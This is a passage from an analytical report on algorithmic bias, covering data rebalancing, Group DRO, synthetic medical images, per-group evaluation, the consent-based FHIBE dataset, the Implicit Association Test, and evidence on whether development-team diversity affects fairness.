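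How differently the model represented the two groups internally was a better guide to whether a group would benefit from balancing the data than the group's scarcity in the original data or its poor initial performance, neither of which was a reliable predictor. In two large radiology models, balancing by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by type of procedure or X-ray angle raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

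This check is useful before an expensive data collection, but Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse it to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups. The study's categories were also coarse, so a model that is insensitive to the balance between white and non-white patients may still lack data on a particular ethnic group.

### Making more of the existing files

A company that cannot collect more data can change how much its existing files count. It can copy the minority group's files (over-sampling), discard some of the majority's (under-sampling), or give each minority file more weight. These weights depend only on the group, whereas weights that correct for past discrimination also depend on the label.

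Suppose the company gives each of the 400 minority files a weight of 25, so that the two groups count equally. In the example of employment gaps, where the right adjustment is −10 points for the majority and +10 for the minority, the model's single adjustment becomes

(10,000 × (−10) + 25 × 400 × 10) / 20,000 = 0

Without the weights it was −9.2. Minority applicants with a gap now score 10 points too low instead of 19, but majority applicants with a gap score 10 points too high. The weights spread the error more evenly but give the model no way to distinguish the two kinds of gap.

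Weighting or copying records also adds no information. If three of the 400 applicants did badly for some unusual reason, the model treats them as 75 people. Under-sampling avoids this but throws away good data. With 400 files from each group, the learning curve gives an error of 10% for both, but the gap has closed only because the model has become worse for the majority.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, tested both methods on pictures of land birds and water birds, in which some combinations of bird and background were rare. With the original 9,000 images, accuracy in the worst-off of the four groups was 37.6%. Copying images until the groups were equal left it at 36.6%. When they instead copied images towards an unequal mix chosen by a formula, it rose to 54.1%, and discarding images towards such a mix brought it to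 84.8%. (Their figures for discarding images until the groups are equal cannot both be right, since the worst group scores higher than the average, but both are about twice the original 37.6% or more.)

Exact balance is therefore not essential. Pan and colleagues used a mathematical model of the same kind of problem to calculate the average accuracy across groups for 117,649 mixes. A perfectly balanced mix gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes gave more than 91.8%.

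Another approach is to train for the worst-off group instead of for the average. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, looks for the model *f* whose highest group error is as low as possible:

minimise over *f* the largest of L₁(*f*), L₂(*f*), …

where L₁ is the average error for the first group, L₂ for the second, and so on. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains the rationale with medical data, in which a group's share may reflect only which tests doctors happened to order. The number of people in a group then has no direct effect on how much the group matters. In the example of employment gaps, Group DRO would also choose an adjustment of 0, because any other value would make one group's error larger.

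If the worst-off group's error is mostly noise, however, Group DRO will keep concentrating on a group it cannot help and may neglect the others. It also requires a group label for every training example. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compared it with other methods on image data in which some groups were extremely small. Software meant to infer the groups automatically struggled when the imbalance was severe. Choosing each method's settings was also unreliable, because the held-back examples used for this included so few from the minority. Earlier tests often had plenty of minority examples for this purpose, so they probably made the methods look more dependable than they are in practice.

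The method that worked most consistently for Delzer and Bender creates new training images by altering existing ones just enough to change the model's decision. These alterations help reveal when the model relies on an irrelevant detail.

### Synthetic examples

Image generators can also produce new examples of a scarce group. For *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) adapted the generator Stable Diffusion to make chest scans for a given age, sex and diagnosis. They produced 40,000 images, with equal numbers for every combination, and used them to train models that detect COVID-19. The table gives the results for ten groups defined by age and sex, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

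| Training images | Average of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 synthetic, followed by 585 real | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Adding synthetic images helped when there were many real ones but hurt when there were few, because the generator's quirks outweighed the real data. Training on the synthetic images first and then on the real ones avoided this problem.

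Ibrahim and colleagues overstate the last result when they describe it as a hundredfold reduction in real data. The generator had been trained on 62,829 other real images, so a hospital with only 585 could not have built it. Those other images also appear to have served as the test set, which may have inflated the scores of the models trained on the generator's output.

Results for chest X-rays are more modest. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) measured how well models distinguished sick patients from healthy ones in each group. Training first on synthetic X-rays narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups by 25.5% on one dataset but only 5.5% on another, and the margins of error overlapped in both cases. *FairGen* (2026) provides some evidence that synthetic data can narrow gaps without making the model worse for the stronger group.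 In one comparison, the score for men, the weaker group, rose from 0.71 to 0.74.

The main difficulty is that the generator needs examples too. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "imbalanced generator problem". In its X-ray data, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had between 47 and 92 images each. A generator trained on so few may depict these patients inaccurately, and a diagnostic model trained on its images will learn those inaccuracies. Generators can also underrepresent darker skin and produce images of skin disease that are unreliable for diagnosis, according to the review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*.

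Ibrahim and colleagues' generator, CompDiff, learns about age, sex and race separately and then combines them. It can generate an X-ray of an elderly Asian woman using what it has learned from other elderly people, other Asian people and other women. When they removed 16 combinations from the training data, CompDiff's images of all 16 were closer to real X-rays than those of two other generators, although its average advantage over one of them was within the margin of error. Two radiologists also rated its images the most realistic of the three. But if a disease looks different in one combination of age, sex and race, a generator trained without examples of that combination can't learn the difference.

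### Testing each group

Disaggregated evaluation shows whether any of these remedies has worked, but it requires enough test cases from each group. The company could conclude very little from four errors among 40 minority applicants. Forty errors among 400 would place the true error rate between about 7% and 13%, enough to show that the model does worse for the minority than for the majority, whose error rate is 6%. But the company has only 400 minority files, and it cannot test a model fairly on files it used for training. It can train several models, each time holding back a different fifth of the files for testing, but a company that wants a reliable result will have to collect data for testing as well as training.

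The evaluation should also separate different kinds of error. For software that detects skin cancer, the review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* recommends reporting missed cancers, false alarms and the reliability of the scores separately for each skin type. Choosing the categories can also be a problem. The usual scale for skin type, the Fitzpatrick scale, was not designed as a general measure of skin tone, and researchers have questioned whether it gives consistent results.

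If a model is tested on enough groups, it will appear to do badly on some by chance. If it works equally well for 20 groups and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. This is one reason *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, another medical review, advises researchers to choose the groups before they see the results and to report the uncertainty for each.

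Synthetic images might help test models on groups with few real cases. Using chest scans, Ibrahim and colleagues checked estimates from a small real test set and a large synthetic one against those from a much larger real set. For groups with fewer than 1,500 images in the small set, the synthetic images gave better estimates, with an average error of 0.081 on the same scale as before, compared with 0.183 for the small real set. For larger groups, the small real set was better. But the generator had learned from many of the images in the large real set, so this test was also easier than what an ordinary hospital would face.

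Developers can avoid some of these problems if they know who is in a dataset before they use it. Labelled Faces in the Wild, a widely used set of news pictures, is 78% male and 84% white, according to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* (2022). Developers who checked those figures first would see that it doesn't represent the public. Good documentation should also record what the collectors removed, such as the pages in African American English that C4's filter deleted.

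One format for such documentation is the datasheet, a set of standard questions about a dataset. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) begins with why the dataset exists and what gap it was meant to fill. It describes the dataset as a test of the fairness and robustness of software that analyses images of people, across different subjects, cameras and surroundings.

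### A dataset built with consent

Most collections of human images come from the web, and the people in them never agreed to take part, so developers who want to test for bias may have to choose between using such images and not testing. Researchers at Sony built FHIBE to give them another option. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, describe its 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. About 45% of the images come from Africa, which supplies at most 3% of the images in several older datasets.

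The people in the pictures gave informed consent and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Their median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage. They can withdraw their images at any time and keep the money, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images as far as possible. The researchers used software to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates.

Tests on FHIBE found that models for eight common tasks, such as detecting faces, tended to do worst on older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. There were many exceptions. One face detector did best on a group of light-skinned Asian women and worst on a group of African men, while another did best on a group of African women and worst on a group of European men. (The dataset records pronouns, so "women" here means people who use "she".)

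The detailed descriptions of each image sometimes helped identify a cause that a developer could fix. Three face-verification systems were less accurate for women, and Xiang and colleagues traced the difference to women's more varied hairstyles. A developer could make the system less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more images of women. Software that labels the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because it handled grey and white beards badly.

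FHIBE also helped explain why tests can give conflicting results. A system for detecting people was more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on FACET, an older dataset. The difference on FHIBE disappeared among images where most of the body was visible, so it probably had more to do with poses and obstructions than with skin tone.

Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images but kept only about a third of them, so each usable image cost about $30. Legal work, quality checks and a data platform cost another $450,000, and 25 people worked on the project at least part-time. At $30 each, a million images would cost $30 million before those other expenses. The method is therefore affordable for test sets but not for the very large collections that developers use to train image models.

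Good pay also attracted fraud. The researchers removed 3,848 images because they suspected that the people who submitted them were not the people pictured. The suppliers had offered higher pay for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, and these groups were over-represented among the suspicious images. Removing the images therefore left even fewer from some of the scarcest groups.

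### Objections to inclusion

Disaggregated evaluation, group weights and Group DRO all require a record of who belongs to which group. *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and campaigners, explains why many organisations avoid collecting this information. Privacy laws restrict the collection of data such as race, religion and sexuality. Many people decline to answer or answer inaccurately, and guesses based on other information are often wrong. A company that finds discrimination in its own records may also become legally liable if it has no plan to correct it. The people recorded face risks too, including having their data used for purposes they never agreed to.

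A company that keeps no such records may still discriminate, but both the company and the people it harms will find this much harder to detect. Testing for discrimination does not require recording everybody's race or religion. A few hundred volunteers from each group may be enough, and the company can keep their data apart from the system that makes decisions. FHIBE shows how to limit what such a test set discloses. It records pronouns because these are usually more public than gender identity, and it gives figures on disability and pregnancy only for the dataset as a whole. Relying on a few hundred volunteers works less well for Group DRO, which needs group labels for the training data.

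Partnership on AI raises a deeper objection, that measuring bias can distract people from asking whether a system should exist. Its example is software that helps to decide who stays in jail before trial. Debate has centred on whether the predictions are biased, although detaining people because of statistical correlations may be the greater wrong. This is a good reason to ask first whether a system should exist, but a weaker reason not to measure bias, because evidence of unequal errors has often led people to question a system in the first place, as it did with COMPAS.

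Some attempts to fill gaps in the data have exploited the people they were supposed to include. According to Prospect, Google allegedly sent contractors to American cities to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards. FHIBE shows that a diverse dataset can be collected more fairly, with informed consent, decent pay and a right to withdraw, though the fraud it encountered shows that this approach requires constant checking.

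The hardest objection is that a group may be better off if machines recognise its members poorly. Software that identifies a minority's faces more accurately is also more useful to a government that wants to track them. Xiang and colleagues warn that collecting more images of marginalised groups can add to their "hypervisibility". Individual consent does not resolve this objection, because a system trained on a thousand volunteers will also get better at recognising members of the group who refused.

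Poor recognition does not reliably protect people, however, because a system that often confuses them, as Rite Aid's did, can still be used to watch them and may also expose them to false accusations. The objection also applies only to some uses. Someone with dark skin may want skin cancer detection software to work well for them but not want face recognition on their street. Where surveillance is the danger, limiting who may use the technology would protect people more dependably than leaving it inaccurate, since a government or company determined to track a group can collect the missing photographs itself.

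## Implicit bias: how the make-up of a development team could matter

Somebody has to notice that a group is missing from the data before a company can collect more about it. Somebody also has to choose the label and decide what to test and how many mistakes to accept. Implicit bias, as the term is used here, enters when few of the people making these decisions belong to the group. The term covers three different things, and people often use evidence for one to argue for another.

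### Associations, ignorance and shared mistakes

Psychologists use "implicit bias" to refer to automatic associations. A developer who believes that women make good engineers may still associate engineering with men more quickly than with women, and this could skew a hasty judgement about an applicant. But women grow up in the same culture and can have the same association, so adding women to the team would not necessarily remove it.

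Ignorance of how other people live is a separate problem. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophical paper named after a slogan of British students protesting against computer-assigned grades, gives an example from Toronto. In 2020, school boards in the area sorted online pupils into virtual classes by surname. The boards were too slow to hire enough teachers, and pupils at the end of the alphabet had to wait an extra two weeks to start. The great majority of pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. This could happen without anyone being prejudiced, and a planner with a surname like Zhou might well have foreseen it.

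Similar people may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five developers has a 30% chance of spotting a certain flaw. If they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If they think so alike that they all spot it or all miss it, the probability is only 30%. Any difference in how they think would help, including differences in training or profession unrelated to race or sex.

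When bias comes from ignorance, it matters who joins the team. If each of the five developers has only a 5% chance of realising that a gap in employment may mean national service, the chance that at least one of them will is 23%. Replacing one of them with someone who has a 90% chance, perhaps because her brothers served, raises it to 92%. A colleague who thinks differently but knows no more about national service than the others would hardly help.

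### The Implicit Association Test

People cannot report associations they are unaware of, so psychologists have to infer them from how people perform on a task, as *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?* explains. The best-known task is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Inzlicht, who has since become a sceptic, recalls in *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle* that he took it that year as a doctoral student, with pictures of Black and white faces and positive and negative words.

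In the version about race, the faces and words appear one at a time, and the person sorts them as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share the other with unpleasant words. In another round the pairings are the other way round. Most scoring today uses a formula of this kind:

*D* = (*M*₂ − *M*₁) / *S*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the person's average response times in the two rounds, and *S* is the standard deviation of their response times across both. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds in the first round and 800 milliseconds in the second, with a standard deviation of 250, scores 0.4. Psychologists read this as a moderate association of white people with pleasant things.

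*Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* points out that a difference in response times is not an act of discrimination. Psychologists have argued for years about how well it predicts discrimination. A favourable review, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), covered 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and people's behaviour, judgements and physical reactions. Asking people about their attitudes did better, at 0.361, but less consistently, and it did worse on sensitive subjects, where people may not answer candidly. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* compared the IAT with three similar tests on 250 outcomes and found an average correlation of only 0.079 for the IAT, and even lower ones for two of the other tests.

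Suppose a company gives its developers the IAT and sends everyone who scores above the median on a course. If scores and discriminatory behaviour both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.274 between them would mean that about 59% of the people on the course discriminate more than the median developer. With a correlation of 0.079, the figure would be 52.5%, compared with 50% if the company chose people at random.

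According to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite tool for measuring implicit bias is still mired in controversy*, supporters and critics of the Implicit Association Test now mostly agree that it is too noisy to identify individuals who are likely to discriminate. The article also reports a large meta-analysis in which changing people's scores did not necessarily change their behaviour. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, finds no evidence that the test measures anything hidden. *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a post on Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, adds that different implicit measures agree poorly with one another.

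Supporters can reasonably reply that many studies measured the behaviour badly, in which case a weak correlation is poor evidence about the test. They can also reasonably argue that a small bias matters when it affects thousands of decisions in the same direction. Gregory Mitchell, Philip Tetlock and others on different sides of the dispute have worked together on a study, *On the relationship between indirect measures*, but Replication Index complains that the group included no critic trained in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement.

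The validity of the Implicit Association Test matters less for machine learning than one might expect, because the Toronto pupils would still have waited two weeks even if the test turned out to be worthless.

### The argument in five steps

The case for blaming the make-up of the team runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who build AI are unrepresentative of the people it affects.
2. People from different groups notice or assume different things.
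3. These differences change how a system works.
4. The changes harm the groups that are absent from the team.
5. No later check catches the harm.

Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020) make a similar case in *No computation without representation*, arguing that greater diversity among designers could have prevented several well-known failures, including the face classifiers that misclassified darker-skinned women and the health-care score that used cost as its label. They may be right about some of these cases, but they argue backwards from known failures, and it is easier to see afterwards what a team should have noticed. They do not compare these failures with the work of more diverse teams, which may also have failed.

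### Who builds AI

The evidence that AI teams are unrepresentative is good, at least for sex. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University, described a "diversity crisis". At the time, women made up 18% of authors at leading AI conferences, 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru recalled being one of six Black people among 8,500 attendees at a major machine-learning conference in 2016.

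More recent figures come from several sources. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) and Fortune (2026) report data from the networking site LinkedIn. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts people who publish AI research, build models or file patents. The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys university departments in North America.

| People | Share who are women | Source |
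|---|---|---|
| New hires in AI roles, United States, 2025 | 26% | Axios |
| New hires as "member of technical staff", a common title at AI laboratories, 2025 | 18% | Axios |
| Heads of AI | 20% | Fortune |
| AI authors and inventors, United States, 2025 | 28% | Stanford HAI |
| Doctoral students in computer science, North America, 2025 | 25% | CRA |
| Data annotators, United States | about 50% | Axios |

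LinkedIn's figures call for some caution, although the sources roughly agree here. West and colleagues distrusted an earlier estimate from the site because it relied on the skills people chose to list and on guesses of their sex from their first names. Stanford HAI also finds that women's share has barely changed since 2010 in almost all of the 21 countries it covers. In 2025 it ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia. The data do not cover China, which is a large gap.

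Figures on race are scarcer and harder to interpret. In Google's report for 2024, Black people made up 5.7% of its workforce and Latino people 7.5% (Fortune, 2025), but these figures cover lawyers and sales staff as well as engineers. Google and Microsoft skipped their 2025 reports (HR Brew, *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI*, 2025), so later changes will be harder to track.

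University data are more detailed. Most of the computer science doctoral students in the CRA survey come from abroad. Among the US residents whose race is known, 5.0% are Black and 7.3% are Hispanic, far below those groups' shares of the population (about 14% and 20%). Of all the students, including those from abroad, only 1.2% are Black US residents, 1.8% are Hispanic US residents and 12.7% are white US residents. Stanford HAI similarly finds that 55% of people who earned American doctorates in AI software fields in 2024 were not US residents. The typical young AI researcher in America is therefore probably not a white American.

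Where companies are based may matter more than where their staff grew up. Of the 95 AI models from 2025 that the research group Epoch AI considers notable, American institutions contributed to 50, Chinese ones to 30 and South Korean ones to five. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. People in most countries use systems built abroad for a market that may not include them.

### Do different people notice different things?

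Some of the best evidence concerns annotators, the people who label training examples or rate a model's answers. Their judgements go directly into the training data, so differences between annotators can change a model even if its developers never discuss those differences.

Maarten Sap and colleagues, in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), asked Americans to rate how toxic online posts were. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The same was true of more conservative annotators. A filter trained on labels from people with strongly racist beliefs would miss more abuse of Black people and remove more posts written by them.

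Those are differences in attitude, however, and race and sex predict attitudes only loosely. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks* (Laura Biester and colleagues, 2022) compared men's and women's labels on four standard language datasets and mostly found no significant difference. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues trained models to predict how individual annotators would judge toxic posts. Adding information about the annotators' social groups, such as gender and age, did not significantly improve the predictions.

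So the second step holds only for some subjects. Who labels a post matters most when the post is about a group of people or written in that group's dialect. Even then, the labels of two members of the same group may differ more than the average labels of two groups, so a company can't get "the Black view" of its data by hiring one Black annotator.

### Where judgement enters a design

Annotators follow instructions someone else wrote. Stinson lists the stages before and after labelling at which bias can enter: selecting the problem, collecting data, designing the algorithm, building the model and using it.

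A development team chooses which problem to work on before it collects any data. Stinson criticises a 2016 attempt to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. Better data could not have fixed it, because conviction records partly reflect whom the police suspect and whom the courts convict. Stinson calls the work negligent because the researchers could easily have read about similar, discredited research by the nineteenth-century eugenicist Francis Galton.

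In the hiring example, the developers decide that the company needs to rank its applicants, though its real problem may be that few members of the minority hear about the job. They choose the supervisor's rating as the label and a test set with 40 minority files, and may not ask whether 40 is enough.

They also decide which mistakes matter, and here a difference in outlook translates directly into a number. Let *c* be the cost of interviewing somebody unsuited and *m* the cost of turning away somebody suited. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the company should interview everyone who scores above

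*c* / (*c* + *m*)

A developer who thinks rejecting a good applicant is as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one will set the threshold at 0.5. A developer who has been unfairly turned away herself may think rejecting a good applicant is twice as bad and set it at 0.33. An applicant who scores 0.4 would then get an interview from the second developer but not the first, even though neither developer has made a technical error.

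This shows how identity could change a design, but there is much less evidence that it does, and most of that evidence is developers' own accounts. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) reports interviews with 25 staff on four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The staff credited diversity with six benefits, including spotting bias and bringing empathy to the work. One of the projects was a translator for Brazilian Sign Language, where a deaf colleague could plausibly notice things that others missed. But the study did not measure whether the more diverse teams had built fairer systems.

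*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026), a companion study, lists a homogeneous team among six warning signs of unfairness. It also draws on 25 professionals and four projects, apparently at the same company, so it should not count as independent support. A few researchers have gathered stronger evidence by running experiments that randomly assign programmers to different conditions.

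### Do models reflect their makers' views?

If developers' outlooks shape their systems, language models might share their makers' opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put questions from American opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of different groups of Americans. Models further trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off people than earlier models did.

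The models may sound like educated American liberals because of their Silicon Valley developers, but the raters are another possible source. OpenAI published a small survey of the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most were under 35 and nearly all had degrees, which fits the pattern, but more came from the Philippines or Bangladesh than from the United States. The models' slant therefore did not come simply from educated American liberals giving their own opinions. The company's written instructions to the raters may have mattered more.

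Maarten Buyl and colleagues compared models from different countries in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024). They asked each model to describe several thousand political figures and then judge whether its own description was favourable. Western and Chinese models differed in whom they described favourably, even when they answered in the same language.

The comparison can't fully support the paper's title, because a Chinese company differs from an American one in its training text, its customers and the laws on what its model may say, as well as in its staff. Censorship law alone could produce a large difference between two models even if their developers held the same views. The result is therefore only weak evidence that developers' identities explain the difference, though it is good evidence that where a model comes from matters.

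### Does the harm fall on absent groups, and does anyone catch it?

Face recognition offers a similar comparison for the fourth step. In NIST's 2019 tests, many algorithms falsely matched East Asian faces far more often than white ones, but some algorithms from Asian developers did not show this gap. An Asian company probably has both more Asian staff and more photographs of Asian people, and NIST suggested that the training data might explain the result. If so, the gap comes from the photographs rather than the staff, and an American company with the same photographs could have done as well.

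Machine-learning systems do not always treat a group worse when it is missing from the development team. Many of the recent language models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women or applicants with Black names, although both groups are underrepresented among AI developers.

Developers do not always catch harms in time. Amazon, whose technical staff were mostly men, found out for itself that its recruiting tool marked women down. But the face classifiers in *Gender Shades* went on sale, and their error rates for darker-skinned women became public only because Buolamwini and Gebru tested them. Buolamwini, who is Black, became interested in the subject after face software failed to detect her own face. This supports the idea that people notice failures that affect them, and shows that they need not work for the company to do so, although outsiders usually notice later.

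A company that reports its model's errors for each group will find many such failures whoever its developers are, so the fifth step is the easiest to break. It still holds quite often. Most of the public documents on AI medical devices that Windecker and colleagues reviewed gave no separate results for men and women.

### Incentives and power

A rival explanation is that developers mostly build what they are paid to build. The health-care score predicted cost, which many buyers cared about and which the insurance claims already contained. A team with more Black members might have seen the problem, but it would have faced the same buyers and worked with the same data.

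West and colleagues focus on power. They ask who benefits from a system, who suffers from it and who gets to decide, and they observe that a system can deepen inequality while working as intended. They connect this to the argument about diversity. In their view, discrimination in the workplace and discrimination in the products are "two versions of the same problem", because the same companies and distribution of power produce both.

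Some of their evidence shows how companies respond when somebody notices a problem. When two researchers, both women of colour, found that Amazon's face-analysis software did worse on darker-skinned women, Amazon first tried to discredit the research. Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, went on to co-lead Google's AI ethics team and left in December 2020 in a bitter dispute. She and her former colleagues say she was "resignated". Google had hired somebody who noticed problems, but that did not give her the authority to fix them.

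The pay figures also fit this explanation. Women hold about half of annotation jobs, which pay a median of $51,000, but got only 18% of new jobs as members of technical staff, which have a median advertised pay of $223,000. Counting everyone who contributes to AI would make the industry look far more gender-balanced than counting only the people who can delay a product.

West and colleagues go too far, however, when they call it "an exercise in futility" to fix individual biases by adjusting a system. Obermeyer and colleagues, working with the manufacturer of the health-care score, removed most of its bias by changing the label. This required the manufacturer's cooperation, but no prior redistribution of power.

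The two explanations lead to different predictions. If identity matters most, a more diverse team should build a fairer system for the same customer and the same budget. If incentives matter most, the same team should build a fairer system once the customer demands results for each group or a regulator threatens a fine. Both could be true, since a team has to notice a problem and also have the means to fix it. Comparing companies cannot show which matters more, because companies with different staff usually also have different customers and managers.

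### When AI writes the code

AI systems now write much of the code at the leading laboratories. Researchers have hardly begun to study how this affects the argument about team make-up, but some consequences seem likely.

Models increasingly make decisions that programmers used to make without thinking, such as how to treat a missing date or a two-part surname. The blind spots in those decisions come from the model's training text and from the people who rated its answers, so the raters' identity matters more and the programmer's matters less. Because many companies use the same few models, they may all make the same mistake. If five teams of people each have a 30% chance of spotting a flaw, at least one will probably catch it, whereas five copies of one model may well all miss it.

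People still make most of the larger decisions, such as what to build and how much error to accept, but fewer people may now make them. If one manager and a set of AI agents replace a team of ten, that manager's assumptions have more influence. Women make up a smaller share of heads of AI than of new hires to AI jobs generally, so the remaining decision-makers may be less representative, at least by sex, than the programmers they used to supervise.

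AI could also make it easier for developers to learn about problems they haven't experienced. A developer who has never taken parental leave can ask an AI model which applicants would be harmed by a feature that measures unbroken employment, and will probably get a sensible answer within seconds. But the developer still has to think to ask, and someone with authority has to be willing to drop the feature.

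## Experiments on developers and on ways to change what they do

Researchers can find out how much developers themselves contribute to bias by giving many of them the same task and comparing the results. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) did this with about 400 machine-learning engineers.

### Four hundred engineers and one assignment

Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of biographical details found in job applications. The data came from an international OECD survey of adult skills. Everyone in the survey had taken the test, so the researchers, unlike most employers, knew their actual scores. Each program predicted the scores of 20,000 new people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The researchers also gave the programs pairs of profiles that differed only in sex, to see whether the predictions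 changed.

About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework. Most had little work experience, although 31% had worked as software engineers for a well-known company. The others were freelancers who averaged almost four years' experience. The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
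|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, but mostly not because of less bias |
| Skewed | The reminder and a short technical guide | Less bias among those who understood the guide, but worse programs overall than with the reminder alone |

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), who registered a plan for the trial under a similar title, describe the skewed data as a "dataset of convenience" containing people who fit stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. Such a sample can mislead a model even if every score in it is correct. Suppose half of all women would score 300 on the test and half would score 200, for an average of 250. If the sample contains 10 high-scoring women and 40 low-scoring women, their average is 220, and a model that knows only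 a person's sex will rate women 30 points too low on average.

The technical guide explained how to correct for this kind of sample, for instance by giving more weight to the people it tends to miss. In the example, a weight of 5 for each high scorer and 1.25 for each low scorer would bring the average back to 250. But an engineer would have to know whom the sample had left out to calculate those weights.

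Cowgill and colleagues conclude that the data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to rewards. This makes sense if an extra hour of work achieves more with good data than with bad.

The engineers' identity made no detectable difference to the bias in their individual programs. Women, members of minorities, and engineers with low scores on an Implicit Association Test about gender and careers did no better than the others. But engineers from the same group, especially the same sex, tended to make similar errors about the same people, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

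If two models' errors have the same standard deviation *s* and a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of their average's errors is

*s* × √((1 + *r*) / 2)

Suppose *s* is 20 points. If *r* is 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 19.0, but if *r* is 0.4, it falls to 16.7. The team members don't need to talk to each other to get this gain in accuracy.

Averaging two models' predictions may not make them fairer. If both models rate women 10 points too low, their average will too. Since the women's programs were about as biased as the men's, the experiment gives a company reason to expect more accurate predictions from a mixed team, but little reason to expect less bias against women. Press coverage blurred the difference between accuracy and bias. Judging from the article's web address, VentureBeat first reported that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias. It later corrected the article,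 which still concludes that more diverse teams will reduce the chance of "compounding biases".

### What the engineers could not change

The published summary by Cowgill and colleagues gives no effect sizes apart from the one-third share, so readers cannot tell how much of the bias "mostly" means. Cowgill's CV (2026) lists the study only as a 2020 conference paper. The data would have caused less of the bias if the researchers had skewed it less.

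The "biased data" in the paper's title were unrepresentative samples that included too few women who did well. This report classes that as reporting bias. The experiment therefore compares reporting bias with implicit bias and does not test data bias, in which the labels or features record discrimination.

The sample also limits what the experiment can show about race. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, or around 20 people, with five in each group. A simple comparison of these 20 with the other 380 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.64 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The comparison of women with men is more informative, since 29% of the engineers were women, but it could easily miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

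Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) make a more basic objection in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish two ways diversity could help. People with different backgrounds may know different things, and people in a mixed group may share more of what they know and examine each other's ideas more critically. The experiment could not test the second because the engineers worked alone.

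It also left little room for the first. The researchers had already chosen what to predict and how to measure success, and they disguised the names of the features. An engineer who knew that an employment gap often meant national service could not have used that knowledge without knowing which column recorded the gap.

This objection limits the result but doesn't make it irrelevant, because many companies do give engineers a problem that someone else has already defined, as Fazelpour and De-Arteaga acknowledge. For such jobs, the experiment suggests that changing who does the programming will do little to reduce bias. It provides very little evidence about the effect of having different people define the problem.

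### Twenty-seven pairs of students

Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, studied an earlier stage of development, when people decide what to build. They randomly paired 54 software students and gave each pair a list of 24 proposed features for a bank's AI lending system. Eight of the features promoted fairness, eight put it at risk and eight were unrelated to it. One risky feature would have flagged applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

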